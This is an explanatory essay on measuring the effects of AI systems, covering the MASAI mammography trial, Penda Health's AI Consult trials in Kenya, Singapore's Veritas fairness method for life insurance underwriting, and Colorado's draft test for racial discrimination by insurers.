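AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. It is harder to tell whether the 76 extra cancers were worth finding. Twenty-three were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. None of the extra cancers in the milk ducts was of the lowest grade, which is reassuring. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thought the results suggested a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the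 lymph nodes. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which tends to grow most slowly, so some overdiagnosis is possible.

The trial's primary endpoint, the result it was designed to measure, was the interval cancer rate. The researchers wanted to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is at most a certain margin worse than the old one, with the margin fixed in advance. They set it at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that AI would save. This threshold is partly a value judgement. At the standard group's rate, it would allow up to about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for nearly halving the work of reading scans.

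The AI-supported group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), called the result a clinically relevant 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The AI-supported group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers reported this only descriptively.

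They also reported that sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. That difference was statistically significant, but the formula has a weakness:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity is 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI-supported group and 262 / (262 + 93) for the standard group. A harmless cancer found at screening adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction, which raises sensitivity. If the AI-supported group had also had 93 interval cancers, its extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, which would be about two thirds of the reported gain.

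Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, many of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have been found. Later rounds could help to tell these two kinds apart, because finding dangerous cancers sooner should eventually lead to fewer advanced ones. In the round that Hernström and colleagues studied, both groups had about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above (73 and 76).

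MASAI cannot show whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. It tested only one AI product with one make of mammography machine, and the radiologists who read the images worked at a single centre and were mostly experienced. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the system misses cancers equally often in different ethnic groups. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

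### When an earlier measure can replace a later one

A surrogate endpoint is an early measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Webb and colleagues count a measure as a surrogate only if reducing it is both necessary and sufficient for a screening test to reduce deaths. They call an early measure that has not met this standard a proxy endpoint, which may still be useful.

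A good surrogate for death must predict it, lie on the path between screening and death, and ideally account for the whole effect of screening on deaths. Webb and colleagues consider the last condition essentially impossible to verify. Women whose tumours are small at diagnosis live longer on average, but a programme can find many more small tumours without preventing a death. Webb and colleagues therefore advise against using early-stage cancers as an endpoint and regard a fall in advanced cancers as a leading candidate.

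Randomised trials can still help show whether an early measure can be trusted. Researchers take many trials that recorded both the early measure and the final outcome, then check whether the trials with the largest improvements in the first also had the largest improvements in the second. Feng and Robbins, in *Cancer Stage Compared With Mortality as End Points in Randomized Clinical Trials*, compared late-stage cancers with cancer deaths in 41 screening trials. IARC (2024), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, reported that the relationship was weak in some cases. A surrogate measure is validated only for the conditions in which researchers tested it. A link between interval cancers and deaths that holds for human readers could be weaker for an AI system that finds a different mix of tumours.

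### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

Randomised comparisons have tested a second medical AI tool on both early measures and patients' results. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice, and red for a warning the officer must read before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

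*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. Then 108 doctors rated the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main part of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

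The ratings have two weaknesses. First, when two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement about whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Second, the doctors saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones. If a clinician always asked about allergies but started recording the answers only after a red warning, the rating would improve without any change in the patient's care. History-taking errors fell the most (32%), which is consistent with better note-taking. The doctors also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, which better note-taking explains less well.

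Korom and colleagues also had newer OpenAI models grade the notes. One of these, GPT-4.1, found 21.5% fewer treatment errors, while the doctors found 12.7% fewer. The researchers suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. A language model had been correcting the clinicians' notes, so another language model might grade them too favorably.

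Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but chance could explain the difference. About 60% of patients had no follow-up answer, and the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. Patients' later behaviour can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted medicine.

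*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that focused on patients' results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failures. These included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and death, but also mistakes such as an inappropriate prescription.

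Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The groups drew very different numbers of patients from each clinic. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. They concluded that the tool had not significantly reduced failures and that any benefit was probably modest.

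The notes improved again. In 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. Better notes therefore seem a poor guide to patient benefit, at least within 14 days, although the trial doesn't rule out a small effect. One reason may be that clinicians often didn't act on the advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%.

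### The cost of measuring closer to health

The table ranks measures from both settings, starting with those furthest from patients' health. The order is debatable in places.

| Measure | Setting | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | Sweden | A count from hospital systems |
| Red warnings left unresolved | Kenya | A software log |
| Errors in clinicians' notes | Kenya | 108 doctors rating 5,666 visits |
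| Cancers detected at screening | Sweden | Test results for 80,000 women at the first check |
| Interval cancers | Sweden | About 106,000 women and at least two years of follow-up |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Kenya | Two rounds of calls, 9,347 patients analysed and an expert panel |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | Kenya | Phone calls, with about 60% of answers missing |
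| Hospital admission or death within 14 days | Kenya | More than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference |
| Death from breast cancer | Sweden (not measured) | Typically 5 to 15 years |

A measure closer to health is not always better evidence. How patients feel is closer to their health than a panel's verdict on whether treatment failed, but the panel's verdict was missing in far fewer cases.

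The outcomes that matter most are often rare, which makes trials large. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' event rates and d is the difference between them. Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,400 people per group. They aimed for 9,000 in total to allow for dropout and for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results. Hospital admission or death affected about 0.4% of the control group. Detecting a fall to 0.3% would require about 56,000 people per group before those allowances. The researchers decided not to extend the trial.

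The length of follow-up also matters. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a condition in a child who may now need surgery. If she had sent the child home, a phone call two weeks later might not have revealed the problem.

### Do models change too fast for trials?

An AI system may be out of date by the time such a trial ends. MASAI's final results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o during the Kenyan trial, and OpenAI had newer models long before the results came out. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark" and expect later models to reason better.

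The objection is strongest for outcomes that take years to appear. The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in 12 weeks, but publication took almost another year, so faster reporting would have helped more than a shorter trial.

Researchers can also release results in stages. MASAI had a planned safety check once about 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers could have stopped the trial then if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000, but it found 6.1. They had this preliminary analysis within two months of enrolling those women. The check protected participants from a serious drop in detection, but the researchers could not tell from the early figures how many interval cancers would follow.

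A finished trial can also help test later versions of the software. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run updated software on them and compare its scores with the women's outcomes. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, shows why this is useful. Transpara 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, which MASAI had used. But it gave that score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for version 1.7, so the update brought no improvement on the measure closer to screening's purpose. Such comparisons cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

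An update to a proven test may not need a full new trial. Webb and colleagues give the example of bowel cancer screening, where a newer stool test replaced an older one without direct evidence of its effect on deaths. Trials had already shown that the older test saved lives. More people took the newer test, and its positive results were more often correct. The case for skipping a full trial is weaker for AI-supported mammography, because no trial has yet shown its effect on deaths. It is weaker still for AI Consult, because it remains unproven that better advice leads to healthier patients. A better model would not by itself stop clinicians from ignoring good warnings.

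Finally, hospitals can keep measuring outcomes after they adopt a system, which Lång and colleagues consider necessary. A screening programme could match its records with a cancer registry and count interval cancers after each software update. Other changes, such as new staff or machines, might distort a simple before-and-after comparison. Webb and colleagues suggest stepped-wedge studies to collect more evidence after a promising early result. In these studies, clinics adopt the system at different times, usually in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. These studies must still wait for interval cancers to appear, but patients can have access to the system in the meantime.

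## Singapore's fairness assessment for life insurance underwriting

A life insurer waits even longer than a screening programme to learn whether its decisions were right. Most people who buy a policy at 35 live for decades, so the insurer can't check this year's underwriting (the decision whether to cover an applicant and at what price) against deaths until long after it has replaced the model it used. Assessing whether the model treats applicants fairly therefore requires something that can be measured sooner.

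Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), organised an early attempt. In November 2018, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018), it released principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for financial firms that use AI and data analytics. The law firm Linklaters counts 14 principles in all. Four concern fairness:

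- Firms should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups through AI-driven decisions, unless they can justify those decisions.
- They should be able to justify using personal attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, as inputs.
- They should regularly check data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias.
- They should regularly review decisions to see that models behave as intended.

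How the principles apply depends mostly on what "justify" means. A life insurer systematically disadvantages smokers and considers that justified because smokers die younger. The principles give no help with questions such as whether the same argument covers people in a poor district, who also die younger.

MAS therefore brought together banks, insurers and technology firms in the Veritas consortium to turn the principles into a procedure. The consortium published its first method with studies of credit scoring and customer marketing, and a revised version in February 2022. The Asian Banker reported that the reinsurer Swiss Re and the consultancy Accenture had applied the revised version to life insurance underwriting. The consortium also studied insurance fraud detection, but used that case for its ethics and accountability methods, so the case adds little on how to measure fairness.

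### Staking a claim

The consortium did not prescribe a measure of fairness. McCalman (2021), who works at Gradient Institute, a non-profit that helped write the first method, explains why in *Assessing AI fairness in finance*, using hiring as an example. One employer uses gender quotas to offset past discrimination, while another hides applicants' gender from the people choosing. Both can defend their approach as fair, but they will hire different people. A method meant for a whole industry can't settle that disagreement, so the people responsible for each system have to state what fairness means for it and how they will measure it, preferably while they are still designing it. They then answer a set of questions, 18 in the original version, and an independent assessor judges the evidence.

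The assessor decides only whether the system meets the firm's stated objectives. Customers, regulators and others can debate whether those objectives were the right ones, if the firm shows them the assessment. One weakness is that a firm can set objectives it already knows it will meet. Publishing the assessments would discourage this, but the method is voluntary and firms have good commercial reasons to keep them private.

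Firms get some help with choosing a measure. They first list the people the system affects and the harms and benefits it may bring them, then work out how to estimate the distribution of those harms and benefits across groups. McCalman's team tried this on an invented system for marketing personal loans. It measured how much the system raised the default rate, compared with customers who came to the bank unprompted, both overall and for groups at particular risk. The team reasoned that if marketing causes someone to take out a loan they would not otherwise have had, the marketing system is partly responsible for the loan's effects on them. Few fairness measures are based on outcomes in this way, and an ordinary check might have compared how often the bank contacted men and women.

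### Who gets the short form

The life insurance case is about an imaginary insurer that wants to sell policies to its existing customers in Singapore. Applying for life insurance usually means filling in a long health questionnaire and sometimes taking medical tests. The insurer uses a model to predict which customers are healthy enough to skip most of this, and offers them "simplified underwriting". The stated objective is to decide faster and at lower cost. *Responsible AI trade-offs in Insurance* (Baldassarre, 2023), a set of slides by a Swiss Re data scientist, shows 63% of existing customers as eligible for a simplified or guaranteed offer at no extra premium.

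The insurer then has to identify who might be disadvantaged. It chose to compare customers by gender and by ethnicity. Baldassarre warns that disadvantages can compound where groups overlap, so a model's results might be acceptable on average for women and for an ethnic minority but poor for women in that minority. The slides recommend consulting stakeholders about which groups to prioritize, since the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

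The model can make two kinds of mistake. It can withhold the short form from a customer who qualifies, who then faces more questions, perhaps a blood test, and a delay during which some people will give up. It can also offer the short form to a customer who doesn't qualify. That customer mostly benefits, while the insurer takes on a risk it has priced too low and may eventually pass the cost on to others. If the concern is harm to applicants, the wrongly withheld offer is the mistake to count, and the insurer did count it. The measure is the false negative rate (FNR):

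FNR = eligible customers who get no offer / all eligible customers

The insurer divides one group's rate by another's. According to Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI*, the insurer aimed for the rates to differ by no more than 20%, a limit it took from the four-fifths rule of thumb for selection rates.

Other measures would have measured this harm less well. Demographic parity would require the insurer to offer the short form equally often to each group, even if one group had more people with serious illnesses. Overall accuracy would combine the two kinds of mistake, so a group could have many offers wrongly withheld and still score well because few offers were made to it in error.

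The model passed the fairness test for ethnicity but failed it for gender. Eligible men were more likely to miss out than eligible women with similar actuarial risk. Swiss Re reports only whether the model passed or failed, not the ratios. The insurer responded by setting separate cut-offs for men and women, which brought the gender ratio within the limit. According to Baldassarre, this slightly reduced the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on eligible and ineligible customers) but left it above the insurer's minimum.

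The last step, justifying the use of personal attributes, is awkward here because the remedy itself uses gender. The insurer now treats a man and a woman with the same score differently to make their groups' error rates similar. FEAT allows this if the insurer can justify it. In many other places it could be illegal because, as the reinsurer PartnerRe (2026) points out in a paper on fairness metrics, direct discrimination on a protected characteristic is widely prohibited.

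### Problems with the 20% limit

The four-fifths rule was meant to compare the shares of people in different groups who get something good. When an insurer applies it to mistakes instead, it allows a larger gap between groups when mistakes are common than when they are rare. Suppose a model wrongly withholds the short form from 3% of eligible men and 2% of eligible women. The ratio is 1.5, which fails, although the gap is only one percentage point. If a worse model withholds it from 48% of eligible men and 40% of eligible women, the ratio is 1.2, which passes, although the gap is eight percentage points.

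A ratio also doesn't show how an insurer met it. If 150 of 1,000 eligible men and 100 of 1,000 eligible women miss out, the insurer can pass by reducing the men's figure to 120, but also by raising the women's figure to 125, which helps nobody. An assessor would have to compare the rates before and after to tell which change the insurer made.

Few researchers have asked the people affected where such limits should lie. *I think this is fair (2025)*, a study of how people without AI training assess fairness, warns that thresholds set by law or by AI experts may not match their expectations. An applicant might well care less about the ratio between men and women than about why one eligible customer in seven has to take a blood test.

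The rate also gives every mistake the same weight. McCalman makes this point about banking, where a cancelled credit card is a nuisance to a wealthy customer and a disaster for someone short of money that month. In life insurance, a wrongly withheld offer matters little to a man whose employer already insures his life, but a great deal to the children of a single parent who abandons the application and dies two years later. To measure this difference, the insurer would have to find out whether the people who didn't get the offer completed the long form, bought cover elsewhere or went without.

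It is also not obvious who counts as "eligible" in real life. The case uses synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, so its designers could know whether each customer was eligible. A real insurer would probably rely on its underwriters' past decisions, which have the same weakness as the claims handlers' labels. If underwriters were too cautious about one ethnic group, the false negative rate would not count the healthy members they wrongly judged ineligible.

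Swiss Re also listed matters it thought regulators should clarify. One is the conflict between fairness testing and data minimisation, the principle that firms should collect no more personal data than they need. An insurer that never asks about ethnicity cannot easily check how its model treats ethnic groups. Another matter is whether decisions made with AI should meet different fairness requirements from other decisions. The question is relevant here because a gap between men and women that looks unacceptable in a model may be smaller than the gap human underwriters produced before it.

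Swiss Re had already helped insurers launch similar systems in South East Asia, with four models in production when it described the case. It used an imaginary insurer to protect customers' privacy. McCalman gives a similar reason for the earlier studies, since an assessment reveals a firm's priorities, its customers and how well its system works. As a result, outsiders can learn how the method would work, but not whether it left any real customer better off. The law firm CNPLaw (2021) wrote that it remained to be seen how the fairness principles would work beyond simulated studies, and the 2022 case was another simulation.

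### Why the choice is forced

In the earlier example of home insurance claims, the system had equal error rates but failed calibration. A second example shows why an insurer usually cannot satisfy every measure and has to choose. Suppose a model flags applicants as high-risk and sends them through full underwriting. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In group A, 200 are high-risk, and in group B, 100 are.

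| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, flagged | 120 | 60 |
| High-risk, not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Low-risk, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Low-risk, not flagged | 720 | 860 |

In each group, the model finds 60% of the high-risk people, and 60% of the people it flags are high-risk. An insurer could reasonably call this even-handed, because a flag is equally likely to be correct in either group. But the model wrongly flags 80 of the 800 low-risk people in group A (10%) and 40 of the 900 in group B (4.4%), so a low-risk member of group A is more than twice as likely to face needless medical questions.

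This follows from the arithmetic, whatever the model. Let p be the share of a group that is high-risk. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of high-risk people whom the model flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are high-risk. In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × TPR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of low-risk people, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate (FPR):

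FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10% for group A and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 4.4% for group B. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the shares of high-risk people do. The exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that finds no high-risk people.

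Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017 in a paper on scores that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result in 2016. They showed that if a risk score is calibrated, the average score of high-risk people and the average score of low-risk people cannot both be the same across groups unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of high-risk people.

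The insurer can equalise the false positive rates if it gives something else up. Suppose 60% of flagged people in each group must be high-risk. The insurer then can't raise group B's false positive rate to 10%, because even a model that found every high-risk person in B would reach only 7.4%. It could lower group A's rate to 4.4%, but it would then find only about 53 of A's 200 high-risk people, or about 27%, while still finding 60% in group B. Alternatively, it could keep finding 60% of high-risk people in each group and flag 50 more healthy people in group B. The error rates would then match, but only 40% of B's flags would be correct and nobody in group A would be better off. A more accurate model for group A would be a better solution, if the insurer could build one.

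In the Swiss Re case, the positive result is an offer, so a healthy person wrongly sent through full underwriting is a false negative rather than a false positive. The mistake is the same, and with rates of 10% and 4.4% this insurer would fail the 20% test badly. That suggests one possible reason for the result on gender. Men die younger on average, so a larger share of them may be high-risk, and a model whose flags were equally reliable for both sexes would then wrongly flag a larger share of healthy men than of healthy women. The synthetic data may have produced the gap in some other way.

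Listing the harms helps an insurer decide which equality to give up. If a healthy applicant who is wrongly flagged only spends ten minutes filling in a second form, the insurer can probably accept unequal false positive rates. If many wrongly flagged people go without insurance, the case for equal error rates is much stronger. McCalman admits that the method doesn't provide a way to weigh different harms and benefits, such as the harm of wrongly refusing one person a loan against the benefit of granting one to someone else, and calls this an unsolved problem.

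### Starting from values or from people's lives

The AI Ethics Impact Group, convened by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Foundation, proposed a broader scheme in 2020. Its VCIO model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Evaluators break a value into criteria that define when a system respects it, choose indicators to show whether the system meets each criterion, and list the possible findings, or observables, for each indicator. For the life insurer, the value might be justice, and the criterion might be that eligible customers have the same chance of the short form whatever their ethnicity. The indicator could be the ratio of false negative rates, with the observables "within 10%", "within 20%", "worse" and "not measured". The group suggested publishing the results like the energy label on a fridge, with a grade from A to G for each of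 six values, including privacy and reliability.

This approach covers much more than Veritas's fairness measures, and it makes each step from value to evidence easy to follow and dispute. But an indicator can also be whether the firm has documented where its data came from, so a firm with excellent documentation might earn good grades for a system that serves its customers badly.

*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), a report from California Polytechnic State University, instead starts from people's lives, using the "capabilities approach" of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. A capability is a real freedom to do or be something, whether or not the person uses it. The twelve capabilities the report lists include bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's material conditions. An evaluator identifies the goals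 of the field where the system will work, picks the capabilities closest to those goals, and looks for established measures of each.

In one example, a hospital is choosing between two AI systems that detect diabetic eye disease. The scorecard counts each missed case as a loss of two quality-adjusted life years (a QALY is a year of life in full health) and six hours of staff time, and each false alarm as a loss of three hours. These figures are illustrative and are the same for both vendors, so the comparison depends on how many mistakes of each kind a system makes. Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, system A misses 10 cases and raises 100 false alarms, while system B misses 15 and raises 40. A's mistakes then add up to 20 QALYs and 360 hours, and B's to 30 QALYs and 210 hours. Choosing A saves ten QALYs for 150 hours of extra work, which most hospitals would consider well worth it. This is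 much harder to see from the error rates alone.

A scorecard of this kind for the life insurer might record how many families had cover when a parent died. That number would reflect the purpose of life insurance much better than a ratio of withheld offers, but it would be much harder to find out. Jenkins and Nericcio believe that a non-expert could apply their method within a few hours. This seems optimistic for any field that lacks a measure like the QALY, which others have already spent decades developing.

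### Adding up values

The usual objection to adding up scores is that the total hides trade-offs between values. We can test this objection with another of Jenkins and Nericcio's examples, in which the US Department of Homeland Security is choosing between two facial recognition products for a secure building. The figures are again illustrative.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs saved | 2.1 | 1.7 |
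| Change in how secure people feel | +2.3 | +1.4 |
| Discomfort about privacy, out of 10 | 7 | 3 |

Suppose an official counts one QALY as equal to one point of felt security, and subtracts discomfort multiplied by a weight w:

total = QALYs + security − w × discomfort

Product A scores 4.4 − 7w and product B scores 3.1 − 3w, so A scores higher whenever the weight w is below 0.325. With a weight of 0.30, A leads by 2.3 to 2.2. With 0.35, B leads by 2.05 to 1.95, although neither product has changed. Someone who saw only the scores of 2.3 and 2.2 would think the products nearly identical, even though A causes more than twice as much discomfort about privacy as B.

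The objection is right about totals published on their own, but weaker against adding up scores in general. The department has to buy one product or neither, and whoever decides will weigh privacy against security whether or not they write down a number. Critics can at least challenge a published weight of 0.30. Jenkins and Nericcio regard some values as incommensurable, meaning that no common unit exists for comparing them, and they leave the final weighing to human judgement or to a separate method for decisions with several criteria. They also note that a scorecard can narrow the options without any weights, because a product that is worse in every row can be dropped.

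Minimum standards can partly solve this problem. An insurer could require the ratio of false negative rates to stay within its limit before it considers anything else, so that good privacy scores could never make up for discrimination. The German group's label reports its six grades separately for much the same reason, although each grade still combines several indicators. Privacy and fairness can also conflict directly. An insurer that deletes data on its customers' ethnicity improves its privacy score but can no longer test for ethnic bias, and its total score rises if the scoring system ignores unmeasured criteria.

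Even a single measure combines results from many people. The people counted in a false negative rate of 10% might be scattered at random, or they might include nearly every eligible customer with well-controlled diabetes. Evaluators can't avoid combining results entirely, but they can publish the component figures so that others can combine them differently.

### The method in 2026

The consortium had 31 members when it released a second version of its software in June 2023, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* (2023). The software has since moved to AI Verify, a Singaporean project for testing AI systems. AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* includes a worked example on predictive underwriting. Users enter their main fairness concern, whether they give priority to benefits or harms, and a threshold, which is 80 in the sample code.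 They can also let the software choose the fairness measure. This saves time, but a user who accepts the automatic choice and the sample threshold has made little judgment of their own about what is fair.

MAS has meanwhile turned to AI risk in general. It consulted on guidelines in November 2025 and published a toolkit with a handbook in March 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes. On 7 October 2026 it issued the final guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability, risk controls throughout a system's life, management of AI bought from others, and effort in proportion to the risk. None of these expectations sets a fairness measure or threshold. According to Digital Policy Alert, the oversight requirements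 take effect in October 2027 and the requirements for life-cycle controls in October 2028.

Insurers in Singapore will therefore probably keep choosing their own measures, but face a supervisor more likely to ask how they manage the risks. France's financial supervisor takes a similar view. In a discussion paper on fairness, it offers reference points for choosing metrics, thresholds and bias corrections, but maintains that these choices cannot be entirely standardised because they depend on the use, the data and the firm's objectives (ACPR, 2026). It adds that methods designed for predictive models cannot be applied directly to generative AI. Colorado's insurance regulator, by contrast, has drafted a single test with fixed thresholds for every life insurer in the state.

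## Colorado's draft test for racial discrimination in life insurance

In July 2021 Colorado passed Senate Bill 21-169, a law on how insurers use data. The Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), says the act prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics, and from using outside data or predictive models in a way that does so. For example, a life insurer might buy an applicant's credit history to help predict how long the applicant will live. If Black applicants have worse credit for reasons unrelated to longevity, the insurer could reject them more often than other applicants without knowing their race. This is proxy discrimination, a difference in treatment that arises because a permitted variable stands in for a protected characteristic.

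The Colorado Revised Statutes, in *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), define unfair discrimination by three conditions. The data or model must correlate with a protected characteristic, and using it must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that characteristic. That outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. A life insurer may charge more to people likely to die sooner, so the law allows a gap between groups to the extent that expected claims explain it. The law has no formula for calculating that limit, and it left the commissioner of insurance to adopt rules on how insurers could show they had tested their systems.

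In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft rule titled *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It would require all life insurers that use outside data in underwriting to run the same annual tests for discrimination, covering only race and ethnicity, and report the results. Each insurer would estimate every applicant's race, compare approval rates and premiums between groups, and look for the variables responsible for any large gap.

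### Estimating race from names and addresses

The law does not require insurers to ask applicants about their race, and they typically have no record of it. The draft therefore prescribes Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the person's surname, then adjusts for first name and neighbourhood:

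P(r | s, f, g) = P(r | s) × P(f | r) × P(g | r) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

Here r is the racial group, s the surname, f the first name and g the area where the person lives. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. His first name belongs to 2 in every 1,000 Black people and 1 in every 1,000 white people. His neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 10,000 white Americans. The probabilities are proportional to 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 for Black and 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2 for white, so he has a one in three chance of being Black. If he moved to a neighbourhood that was home to 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans, the chance would rise to 89%.

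The formula assumes that, within each racial group, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated. This is not quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

The regressions in the draft use a yes-or-no indicator for each group, so the insurer has to turn these probabilities into a single label. The draft doesn't specify how. An insurer that chose the most probable group would class the man in the example as white, while one that required 80% certainty could not class him at all. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), the profession's public policy body, warned the regulator that such choices, and the choice between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, could change whether an insurer appears to discriminate. The draft recognises only four groups (Hispanic, Black, Asian Pacific Islander and white), which leaves no obvious place for Native Americans.

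*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared BIFSG's estimates with the self-reported race of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters. It assigned each voter to the group that BIFSG rated most probable.

| Classed as | Black by self-report | White by self-report | Other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 280,480 (73.9%) | 82,036 (21.6%) | 17,165 (4.5%) | 379,681 |
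| White | 140,072 (10.7%) | 1,126,267 (86.1%) | 41,613 (3.2%) | 1,307,952 |

BIFSG classed nearly a third of the Black voters as white, despite these seemingly respectable figures. Black people would probably make up a smaller share of those classed as white in Colorado, which has proportionally fewer Black residents than North Carolina.

### Comparing approval rates

The insurer next runs a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no result to several variables at once:

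log[P(approved) / P(refused)] = a + b₁ × Hispanic + b₂ × Black + b₃ × API + c × controls

API stands for Asian Pacific Islander. Each group's coefficient (the number that multiplies its variable) shows how the group's odds of approval differ from those of white applicants when the controls are equal. The draft permits five controls: policy type, face amount (the sum the insurer pays on death), age, gender and tobacco use.

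An insurer needs to test approvals further only if the gap passes two thresholds. First, its p-value must be below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real difference. If it is, the insurer converts the coefficient into a difference in approval rates, which must be at least five percentage points.

Errors in estimated race can keep a real gap below five points. Suppose an insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 73% of Black applicants, and the controls make no difference. Of those classed as Black, 70% are Black and the rest are white. Of those classed as white, 5% are Black. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to approval, so a Black applicant whom BIFSG classes as white has the same chance of approval as any other Black applicant. The approval rates are then:

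classed as Black: 0.70 × 73% + 0.30 × 80% = 75.10%

classed as white: 0.05 × 73% + 0.95 × 80% = 79.65%

The true gap is seven points, but the insurer measures 4.55 and passes. Under these assumptions, the measured gap is 0.65 times the true gap (0.70 − 0.05), so the true gap would have to reach about 7.7 points before the insurer had to investigate. Collecting more applications would not correct this, because they would contain the same proportion of errors.

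A larger gap can also pass if the insurer has too few applicants for the gap to be statistically significant. Suppose the insurer approves 80% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants, and the measured gap is 6.5 points, which is above the threshold. With 100 applicants classed as Black and 2,000 classed as white, the p-value is about 0.12. A gap at least this large would appear by chance in roughly one test in eight, so the insurer passes. With about 160 and 3,200 applicants, the same gap would be statistically significant.

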